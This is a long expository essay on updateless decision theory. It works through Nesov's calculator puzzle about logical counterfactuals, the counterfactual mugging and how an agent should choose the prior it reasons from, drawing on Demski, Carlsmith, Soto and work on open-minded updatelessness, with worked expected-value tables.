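FAWS had said there was a 99% chance that Q is even, in which case the instruction affects 1% of worlds, and a 1% chance that Q is odd, in which case it affects 99%. Nesov first objected that this was updating on the display, because the two parities are equally likely before you look at it. FAWS replied that "even" could be replaced with "the same parity as the display", so that you could choose the policy before seeing anything. You can know that a 99% reliable calculator has a 99% chance of being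 right in a world picked at random without knowing what it displays.

Nesov also complained that the formula seemed to combine several strategies, since one term gave full marks for writing "odd" everywhere and another for writing "even" everywhere. FAWS answered that it described a single strategy, to write whatever the calculator displayed in the world Omega visited, which produces different answers depending on where Omega goes. Nesov replied that the problem statement had already settled this, because the calculator displays "even" in the world where Omega appears.

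Nesov thought a strategy only had to specify what to write on the two kinds of sheet, while FAWS treated "even" as one of two inputs the agent might have received. McAllister's statement of the theory makes explicit that you have to specify the set of inputs an agent might receive before you can describe the agent. But the theory doesn't specify whether the display "odd", together with a visit from Omega, belongs in that set.

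FAWS's tie doesn't come simply from including more situations, however. Keep the rule that Omega visits a world at random, but count only the cases in which that world's display says "even". These have a prior probability of 0.495 with Q even and 0.005 with Q odd. Taking the value of each case to be the percentage of all sheets that are correct, the restricted sums are:

- Dictating "even": 0.495 × 100 + 0.005 × 0 = 49.5
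- Dictating "odd": 0.495 × 99 + 0.005 × 99 = 49.5

A random visit is much more likely to reach an "even" world if Q is even, so the policies still tie, even though "even" is now fixed and nobody has updated. Under Nesov's reading, whether Q is even or odd, Omega acts on what you would say on seeing "even", so being asked in an "even" world is no evidence about Q's parity.

FAWS made nearly the same point. If Omega were known to arrive only in "even" worlds, FAWS wrote, the probability of "even" being correct would be 50% no matter what, and the instruction would be equally likely to affect 99% of worlds or 1%. Nesov's loss of 49 points comes from these numbers. The two calculations therefore conflict only because they assume different rules for when Omega appears, and Nesov's description of the puzzle doesn't specify a rule.

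### Filling in the missing rule

The commenter shokwave also noticed the gap, and asked whether Omega had searched for a world with a faulty calculator, searched for one where Q is odd, or picked a world at random. Someone else suggested that this question was central, because the problem would change if Omega didn't always ask about the result you hadn't seen.

Nesov agreed that the answer depends on the rule. Since the problem didn't specify one, he proposed to "assume uncertainty". In his example, Omega always appears when you observe "even" and had pasta for breakfast. Your breakfast has nothing to do with the parity of Q, so a condition like this gives no evidence about whether Q is even.

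Besides expressing uncertainty, the example stipulates that Omega appears on "even", which FAWS disputed. Nesov's story is compatible with several other rules, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter. In each case below, you either always dictate the result on your own display or always dictate the opposite, and Omega uses your instruction only on sheets in worlds where the other result appeared.

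| When Omega asks you | Dictate what you see | Dictate the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Whenever the display says "even", and never otherwise | 50 | 99 |
| In one world picked at random | 99 | 99 |
| In every world, whatever the display says | 1 | 99 |
| In one world picked from those where the calculator is right | 100 | 99 |

Dictating the opposite always scores 99, because each affected sheet ends up with the result its own calculator displayed. Dictating what you see scores anywhere from 1 to 100.

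In the third row, the version of you that sees "even" controls the "odd" sheets, and the version that sees "odd" controls the "even" sheets. If both dictate what they see, every sheet gets the opposite of its own calculator's result, so 99% of the sheets are wrong. One commenter gave an argument of this kind for telling Omega to write "odd", reasoning that if your choice for the other world also determines what the other version of you chooses for yours, you should choose "odd" there to get "even" here.

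The second and third rows both let Omega appear with either display, so widening the boundary to include both displays isn't enough to determine the answer. The agent also needs to know how often Omega appears in each kind of world, and how that depends on Q. Nesov raised this when he asked where FAWS's formula included the probability of Omega appearing on either side. FAWS replied that the factor of 0.99 for a correct display accounted for it, which is right if Omega's visit is random.

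If you take the proposal to assume uncertainty literally, you spread your probability over the possible rules and average the results. Dictating "even", which is what you see, gains 1 point under the last rule and loses 49 under the first. Even if you ignored the third rule, this would be worthwhile only if you thought the last rule at least 49 times as probable as the first, and the puzzle gives no reason to think so. Nesov's answer is therefore sensible for someone who doesn't know the rule, although the size of its advantage depends on the probabilities they assign.

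### Where the other worlds diverge

Some readers were unsure which worlds Omega was describing. One asked at what point the "odd" world diverges from the actual one. This commenter said you should answer "even" if Omega only changes what the display shows, but "odd" if Omega fixes an error in the calculator's workings. In the first case, the calculator has still computed "even", so your evidence about Q is as good as before. In the second, the calculator must have been wrong about Q until Omega repaired it.

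Another commenter argued that Q causes the calculator's result, so setting the result by hand breaks that link and the new display is no evidence about Q. The commenter suspected that the discussion had shifted from such interventions to an ordinary conditional reading, in which the display shows "odd" for the usual reasons.

Nesov intended the conditional reading. He explained that Omega doesn't touch any calculator, and that a counterfactual is an event rather than one particular possible world. The instruction applies to all the possible worlds where the display shows "odd", for whatever reason. In most of those worlds, weighted by the prior, the calculator works properly and Q is odd. If there were no such worlds, Omega could keep its promise by doing nothing.

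Shokwave reached "odd" by considering the worlds where the display says "odd". In such a world, either Q is even and the calculator is faulty, or Q is odd and the calculator works. Both parities were equally likely to begin with, and the calculator works 99% of the time, so the second case is 99 times as probable. Shokwave thought that calling a world counterfactual meant setting aside what you had observed in your own. Nesov called this the correct updateless analysis, but added that finding it wasn't the purpose of the puzzle.

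FAWS objected that the reasoning would be right only if Q could differ between your world and the other one. It can't, so either Q is even in both and only your calculator is right, or Q is odd in both and only the other one is right. The four-row table is consistent with this, because each instruction is judged once assuming Q is even everywhere and once assuming it is odd everywhere.

Shokwave also considered treating Omega's description of the "odd" world as a second reading from the same calculator. The "even" and "odd" readings would then cancel, leaving the two parities equally likely. But another commenter pointed out that Omega was always going to describe a world with the opposite display. A real second reading could have shown "even" again, so Omega's description isn't like one.

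One participant modelled the puzzle with different possible worlds and still agreed with Nesov's ranking. The participant supposed 99 worlds where the calculator is correct and one where it isn't, rather than sorting worlds by what it displays, and counted the correct sheets. This model gave a 50% chance to Omega making its offer where the calculator is correct. Nesov questioned that figure because the calculator is correct in 99% of "even" worlds, but 50% is the prior probability that "even" is the right answer. Using 50%, copying your answer gives an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 correct sheets, and doing the opposite gives 99. The participant concluded that the two approaches differed only by a rearrangement of terms.

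### Does knowledge carry over to the other worlds?

Nesov meant the puzzle to contrast what he called logical knowledge, which you get by thinking, with observational knowledge, which you get by looking at something like a calculator display. After reading the display, you seem to know that Q is even. If you do, Q should be even in every possible world, because a formula can't have different values in different worlds. Yet in Nesov's analysis you shouldn't use this knowledge when filling in the other sheets. He asked why observational knowledge works in your own possible worlds but not in counterfactual ones, and whether logical knowledge could fail in the same way.

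A participant imagined that Fermi and von Neumann had worked out the correct answer long ago and put it in a safe. That answer stays the same whatever the display shows and whatever anyone writes on a test sheet. Two of the four rows in the table are therefore mathematically impossible, but the agent has to include them because it doesn't know which two they are.

Another commenter asked whether anything important would change if Q were replaced by a coin in a sealed box, which you examine with an unreliable scanner. The four prior probabilities would be the same, so the expected values would be too. But the coin could really have landed the other way. An updateless agent in Nesov's puzzle treats its uncertainty about a piece of arithmetic like uncertainty about a coin.

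Nesov proposed a harder variant after someone joked that they would work out the real answer with pen and paper. In your own world, you use a method that is wrong only one time in a trillion and find that Q is even. In the worlds where you control the answer, you know only of an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it displays "odd". He said that updateless analysis still uses the old calculator's answer.

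The arithmetic supports this under his rule for when Omega appears. The prior probability that the old calculator displays "odd" and Q is even is 0.05, and the prior probability that it displays "odd" and Q is odd is 0.45, so an "odd" display is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. Across all the sheets in the calculator's worlds, dictating "odd" is worth 90 and dictating "even" is worth 50. The result is the same whether your own method is wrong one time in a trillion or one time in three, because its reliability doesn't enter the calculation.

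If Omega instead visits you at random, regardless of the answer your method gives, the advice reverses. Your answer is almost certain to be correct, so copying it makes nearly every sheet correct and is worth almost 100, while leaving the old calculator's answers in place is still worth 90. In the original puzzle, the random visit led to a tie only because the calculator in your world was exactly as reliable as those in the others. Once your method is more reliable, the two boundaries lead to opposite actions, even though both calculations rank policies by prior expected utility.

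Nesov concluded that knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it. He extended this to mathematical proof in a version he called "Counterfactual Proof". He argued that you can never be absolutely sure a proof contains no mistake, so in the counterfactual you should trust an old calculator over your own proof.

The calculations don't support a conclusion this broad. With the random visit, an updateless agent does use its reliable method's answer to fill in the other sheets, because Omega would probably have found the agent with the opposite answer if Q had been odd. Under Nesov's rule, Omega acts on what you would say after getting the answer "even", whether or not that answer is correct, so a policy of passing it on spreads the rare mistakes as widely as the correct results. Whether knowledge carries over therefore depends on how Omega selects the situation in which it asks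 you, not only on whether you got the knowledge by observation or by proof.

One commenter saw no essential difference between the two kinds of knowledge, since you also observe the results of your own reasoning. Nesov came close to this view later in the discussion, when he said he was no longer sure in what sense anything could be logically known and not in some sense just observed. He acknowledged that the problem statement calls the display an "observation" although the theory has no technical equivalent.

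The participant he was answering had a similar worry about thought experiments in general. They usually begin with Omega convincing you that it is trustworthy. You then have to divide what it tells you into facts you may rely on and observations you mustn't update on. The participant called this "very shady" and hoped someone would eventually sort it out.

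## From which state of knowledge should the boundary be drawn?

When you meet Omega in the counterfactual mugging, you learn what the game is and that the coin landed tails. The usual analysis treats the game as known and the coin as undecided. An agent could also treat both as known, which means updating and refusing to pay, or treat neither as known and reason from what it believed before Omega appeared. Each of these states of knowledge has its own boundary event. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing one.

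### Setting aside only the coin

Most discussions implicitly include in the boundary event every possible world in which the problem description is true, however the coin lands. The description also specifies that the coin is fair.

Nesov defended this rule in 2020 but conceded much of the case against it. The agent is never in the state of knowledge that the rule uses, so someone has to construct that state by keeping the description and removing the toss. Nesov saw no reason to remove the toss and not the description, since an updateless agent tries to set aside everything it knows. But removing only the toss leaves a problem the agent can solve, and he thought an agent that notices this will commit to the solution.

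Describing the problem differently can change the answer. Nesov accepted that you should refuse to pay Omega if you know that a Nomega who punishes people for paying Omega is also at work. If you merely can't rule out such a Nomega, you still pay.

Being able to solve the problem can't be the whole justification, because the problem is even easier if the agent keeps the coin result and only has to compare losing $100 with losing nothing. The rule seems to require an agent to forget as much as it can while still being able to calculate. Nesov wrote something close to this in a later comment. An agent that knows too little can't compute the best policy or even write it down, so in practice it has to forget less and decide how much to forget. His comment doesn't give a stopping point. An agent that could handle one more row in its table could stop assuming that Nomega is absent, and its answer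 might change.

Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that readers of the mugging are told the coin landed tails and, without noticing, turn this into a prior with even odds. Newcomb's problem doesn't need this step, because its description already gives the probabilities an updateless agent would use. An author can avoid the ambiguity by stating the prior as part of the problem, but someone who actually meets Omega isn't told which prior to use.

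### Going back before every observation

Dai's original theory, taken literally, has a simpler rule. The boundary event contains every world that had a positive probability before the agent observed anything. Omega's announcement that the coin is fair is then an observation like any other, so the agent can't take the 0.5 from it. It has to use the weights its own prior gives to the worlds where Omega offers this game and the coin lands heads, and to those where Omega offers it and the coin lands tails.

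The exact odds turn out to matter little. If heads makes up a share h of the combined weight, paying is better across these worlds whenever

10,000 × h > 100 × (1 − h),

which is true if h is more than 1/101, or about 1%. A prior with no reason to favour either side of the coin easily meets this condition. The answer then depends on everything else in the prior, including how much weight it gives to Nomega.

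The probability of 0.5 is harder to get if Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version in which Omega asks for $1,000 if a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, Omega pays $1 million to people who would have handed over the $1,000. He used a digit of π so that nobody could justify paying by caring about versions of themselves in other quantum branches. An agent whose prior included all of mathematics would assign probability 1 to the digit's actual parity. If the digit is odd, that agent refuses to pay, because its boundary event contains no world in which Omega pays. To get even odds, an agent has to go back to a state of knowledge that included some mathematics but not this digit.

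Carlsmith is sympathetic to following the policy you would have wanted to commit to, but he doubts that anyone knows which epistemic position to judge policies from. You could rewind your beliefs to childhood or to before you were born, but it is unclear what a mind at that point would know about logic, or what probability it would give to 2 + 2 = 5. Your earlier selves were also more ignorant than you and may have held a religion you have since rejected. You could instead imagine a much wiser version of your childhood self, but it would still have to be ignorant in whatever way the thought experiment requires. Carlsmith points out that the right position may be one that nobody has ever occupied.

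Carlsmith is just as unsure what policy such a position would recommend. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the policy might be to pay the driver on reaching the city, or it might be never to get into the car, to discourage your younger self from making reckless trips into the desert. Ordinary decision theories guard against such strange conclusions with the principle that you should take the best option when you know for certain what each one yields. He doesn't think that breaking this principle is enough to refute a theory, but he worries about what an agent might do without it.

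In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) raise a related worry about agents with limited computing power, whose starting prior they call "terrible". They work with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. These probabilities improve as the method computes for longer, but the early ones can be almost anything, so there is little reason to choose a policy because it looks best by them.

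With a good prior, however, reasoning from the earliest state of knowledge can settle which observations to use. Demski and colleagues show this with a mugging in which Omega asks you for $10 if a coin lands on one side and may pay you $100 if it lands on the other. The coin may be biased, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and you watch some practice tosses before the real one. Suppose that after watching them, you believe the coin has a 95% chance of landing on the side where you are asked to pay.

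If Omega predicts what you would do after seeing those practice tosses, paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so you should refuse. Paying would be worthwhile only if the chance of the coin landing on the side where you are asked to pay were below 10/11, or about 91%. But Omega might instead pay with a probability equal to your overall chance of handing over the money, averaged over all the practice tosses you could have seen. Being willing to pay after these tosses then raises your expected reward whichever practice tosses you see, and the coin has an average chance of 0.5 of landing on the side where Omega pays. If q is the probability of seeing these tosses, being willing to pay after them adds q × (0.5 × $100 − 0.95 × $10) = q × $40.50 to your expected winnings, so you should pay.

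The agent compares complete policies under its original prior, so it doesn't have to decide in advance whether the practice tosses belong inside the description. It acts as if it had updated on the tosses only when Omega's prediction takes them into account. This works because the prior describes Omega's method correctly, which a prior formed before any observation would do only by luck.

### Revising the prior over time

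Demski's post proposes letting the starting point move. It begins with a mugging in which Omega returns every week, forever, and always uses the same coin toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100 each week. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted you would pay on tails. Demski then replaces the coin with a binary digit of π.

An agent that follows the standard theory pays forever. It assigns each value of the digit a prior probability of 0.5, so each payment has an expected value of $4,950, however many came before it. (Demski discounts later weeks to keep the totals finite, which doesn't affect the comparison.) After 100 weeks, the agent has given up $10,000 to benefit a world where π has a different digit. Demski expects that by then, many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish.

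Let P₀ be the agent's original prior and Pₙ the result of updating it on the first n things the agent learns. In the alternative, the agent at time t chooses the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) can be much smaller than t but must grow without limit. Demski calls this condition "Eventual Learning", and it means that the agent can leave any given fact out of its prior for a long time, but not permanently.

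Suppose the agent updates its prior on each fact 52 weeks after learning it, and its original prior describes Omega's game. If Omega uses the same digit every week, the agent pays 52 times and then stops. If Omega uses a new digit each week, the latest result is never in the prior when the agent has to decide, so it can go on paying. Delayed updating also helps an agent whose original prior was too broad. After a year, the agent has updated on living on Earth, so it no longer gives up money on Earth to please the inhabitants of Lizard World.

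The original mugging is a difficult case for this rule. If Omega explains the game and reports tails on the same day, both facts enter the prior together a year later. Until then, the agent judges policies by a prior that includes neither fact, and pays only if that prior happens to favour paying. After that, the prior includes the tails result, and the agent refuses. The usual analysis requires a prior that includes the game but not the result of the coin toss, and the rule can produce one only if the agent has had earlier experience of Omega.

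Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that an agent can follow the standard theory and never act on what it has learned. He doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also considers keeping the standard theory but limiting how much the prior lets one possible world depend on what the agent does in others. He leaves open whether any prior can do this and still be broad enough to learn from.

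### Why an agent might distrust its own prior

In the post's dialogue, an imagined critic argues that an agent must trust its prior because it judges no other description of the world to be more accurate. Demski answers that you can think someone else's beliefs are better than yours without knowing what those beliefs are. Alice might trust Bob's judgement because he has seen more of the evidence, and she might trust her own future beliefs for the same reason.

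He then supposes that we could build an updateless AI with exactly the right values and only had to choose its prior. The critic would give it our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. If we had narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, we would want the machine to find out which was right and use that one. Demski thinks we are in the same position as the machine, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

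A commenter replied that ordinary updateless decision theory already handles such cases. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long computation would reveal which is which. An updateless agent that has time for the computation will run it and open the one with $100, because this policy has the highest expected utility under its prior.

Demski agreed that this works if each hypothesis concerns only its own world, and gave an example in which it doesn't. An agent is unsure whether rainbows or puppies are valuable, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. The agent will observe which hypothesis is true. But each hypothesis might also place value on what the agent would do in the world where the other is true. Demski calls hypotheses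 of this kind "nosy neighbors". With his numbers, the expected values are:

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

In the right-hand column, the agent does best by making rainbows everywhere and ignoring what it observes. Demski admits that such hypotheses may be nonsense, but he thinks a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to exclude without learning.

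Other commenters questioned the repeated mugging itself. One compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another, who expected to live 50 more years, was happy to keep paying. Weekly payments over 50 years would total $260,000, compared with $26 million received in the other world. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

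Another commenter objected that there is no general test for which facts an agent can safely update on, because for any fact, some predictor could punish the agent for updating on it. Demski replied that an agent could accept Omega's offer some of the time, securing part of the gain without sacrificing too much in any one world. In the post, he illustrates this by treating the two worlds as parties to a bargain. You have $500, Omega will come five times, and you choose the number of payments that maximizes the product of your final wealth in the two worlds.

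| Payments | Wealth where Omega pays | Wealth where you pay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Two payments are best. Demski admits that bargaining doesn't directly apply to the mugging, because you get nothing in return in the world where you pay. He has to assume that the payments are part of a larger agreement between possible worlds.

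In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), its author, Martín Soto, grants that updatelessness is exactly what you need if you have a prior and only want to maximize expected value according to it. He objects that agents in complex environments would probably do worse on average, because they would be stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another. He doesn't think an agent can avoid these problems by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. That decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so other agents could still take advantage of its knowledge.

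### New possibilities without new evidence

An agent can also revise its prior without updating on what it observes. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that haven't thought of every relevant possibility. They call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had from the start. It then follows the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior, among the policies consistent with what it has already done.

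Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her perfectly. If Alice would dare whatever her opponent did, a normal opponent swerves and she gets 0. She gets -1 if she swerves in response to a dare, and -10 if they crash. Alice plans to dare, but her opponent dares too, and she considers for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and dare no matter what.

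Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have assigned from the start to her opponent being crazy. Always daring is worth −10 × c and swerving in response to a dare is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is more than 0.1. Her opponent's dare changes her choice only by bringing to mind the possibility that the opponent is crazy, and she doesn't treat it as evidence for that possibility.

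A normal opponent who foresees this can dare so that Alice thinks of crazy opponents and swerves. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always both protect an agent from such exploitation and select the best policy by its revised prior. They prefer to select the best policy. In response to a reader who thought that revoking a commitment gives up value, the LessWrong version of *Open-minded updatelessness* argues that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it does what would have been optimal if it had been fully aware from the start. Another reader worried that agents would race to plant ideas in each other's minds. The response was that others can gain only by making you aware of things you would have wanted to know anyway.

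In the mugging, this rule lets someone who has never heard of Omega add Omega to their prior without updating on the report of tails. Heads and tails still have equal weight, so the person pays if nothing else in the revised prior outweighs Omega. But a person who has thought of Omega can easily think of Nomega too, and then has to decide how probable Nomega should have been from the start.

Reverse Bayesianism, one proposal for assigning these probabilities, keeps the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged. If you thought a world with no predictors was 99 times as probable as one with Omega, you would still think so after adding Nomega. This doesn't determine how probable Nomega is, so it can't settle whether to pay. *Belief revision for growing awareness* uses counterexamples to argue that rationality doesn't always require keeping the ratios. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025)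 suggests that an agent could hold several priors with different degrees of confidence. A new idea could then lead the agent to switch from its favourite prior to another.

### Would an agent keep its own rule?

An agent that plans to revise its prior has a reason to stop itself from doing so. In the first week, the agent that pays Omega for 52 weeks and then refuses can foresee the change. By its prior at that time, each later refusal gives up $4,950 in expected value, so it would bind itself to keep paying if it could. Demski's imagined critic raises this objection, and Demski replies that nobody had proved that a standard updateless agent would leave itself unmodified either.

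In the 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues give proofs of this kind, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They ask when an agent would strictly prefer to take an action that forces its own later choices. Their simplest theorem covers agents that choose a whole policy at once, and assumes that utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on how it reaches its decisions. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy then produces the same behaviour without it and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, which leaves it no later decision to trust.

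The other theorems concern agents that choose one action at a time, as in Dai's first version of the theory. These agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose you press a red or green button, lose your memory of doing so, and then choose again, knowing that this is your second turn. You get $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If, under your prior, you probably press red on the other turn, pressing red now looks better too, so you may miss the $10. Such an agent would gain by binding itself to press green.

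One theorem rules out such failures by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. A more ambitious theorem relies on the agent's prior beliefs about itself. The agent must be certain that it will choose by the updateless rule, and it must expect that choice to be worth at least as much as if it already knew which action the rule would select. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also needs assumptions that rule out certain coordination failures, and it allows each self-modification to change only one other choice.

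These theorems all use the same prior to evaluate every choice, so they don't help an agent decide which prior to have. They apply equally to an agent whose prior gives Lizard World half the total weight. They also apply to an agent that always uses the same boundary event, provided its policy doesn't affect which worlds are in that event, because this amounts to having a prior confined to those worlds. An agent that only ever counted worlds where the coin lands tails could satisfy the theorems while refusing to pay Omega. The open-minded agent changes its prior, so the theorems don't cover it.

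### Following a shared core

In later comments, Nesov described the problem as a choice between agents. Forgetting something turns you into a more ignorant agent. You could instead keep your knowledge and follow the policy that agent would choose. He compared this to acausal trade, in which agents that can't affect each other cooperate by reasoning about what the others will do. You choose which agent to follow based on what kind of agent it is, before looking at the policy it recommends. Versions of you in different possible worlds can all follow the same agent, which Nesov called their "updateless core".

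In the mugging, the versions of you on heads and tails could share a core that knows Omega's terms but not the result of the toss. The core would choose to pay, and the version on tails would carry this out. Nesov suggested that the common knowledge between two agents could serve as this core, if it takes the form of an agent. If both versions of you know the rules of the game, the core includes the rules but not the result of the toss, which may be a reason to set aside only the result.

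The answer still depends on which versions belong to the group. If you include the version of you that meets Nomega, not everyone in the group knows that Omega is present, and the core has to consider both beings. If you include only the versions that saw tails, the core knows the coin landed tails and refuses to pay. A commenter on Demski's post suggested that there might be a practical limit, since an agent finds it harder to coordinate with versions of itself that are less like it. The commenter expected an agent to form many local commitments and then coordinate them as it becomes more capable. This would let the boundary grow, but the agent would still need to decide which versions to start with.

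Nesov thought the core could forget even more than standard updateless decision theory requires, including the laws of the agent's world and the original form of its preferences. The agent would only need to judge in advance that following such a core was a good idea.

Nesov also questioned whether the core should maximize expected utility at all. The usual arguments for expected utility rely on coherence between an agent's decisions. An updateless agent makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so Nesov saw nothing for that decision to be coherent with and no reason for the agent's preferences to take the form of expected utility. For example, an agent that cared only about the worst possible outcome would refuse to pay Omega, because paying could lose $100 and refusing can't lose anything. If it made this choice once and for all, its later actions could never conflict with the choice.

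This argument works best against justifications based on what an agent does over a series of choices. But Savage's postulates also constrain preferences between options the agent will never face, so someone who makes only one choice in their life can still violate the sure-thing principle in their preferences about hypothetical bets. Nesov found coherence appealing as a principle in its own right, and thought that this called updatelessness into question. If he is right that a single choice of policy needs no expected utility, an agent could settle which worlds to consider and still have no reason to compute expected utility over them.
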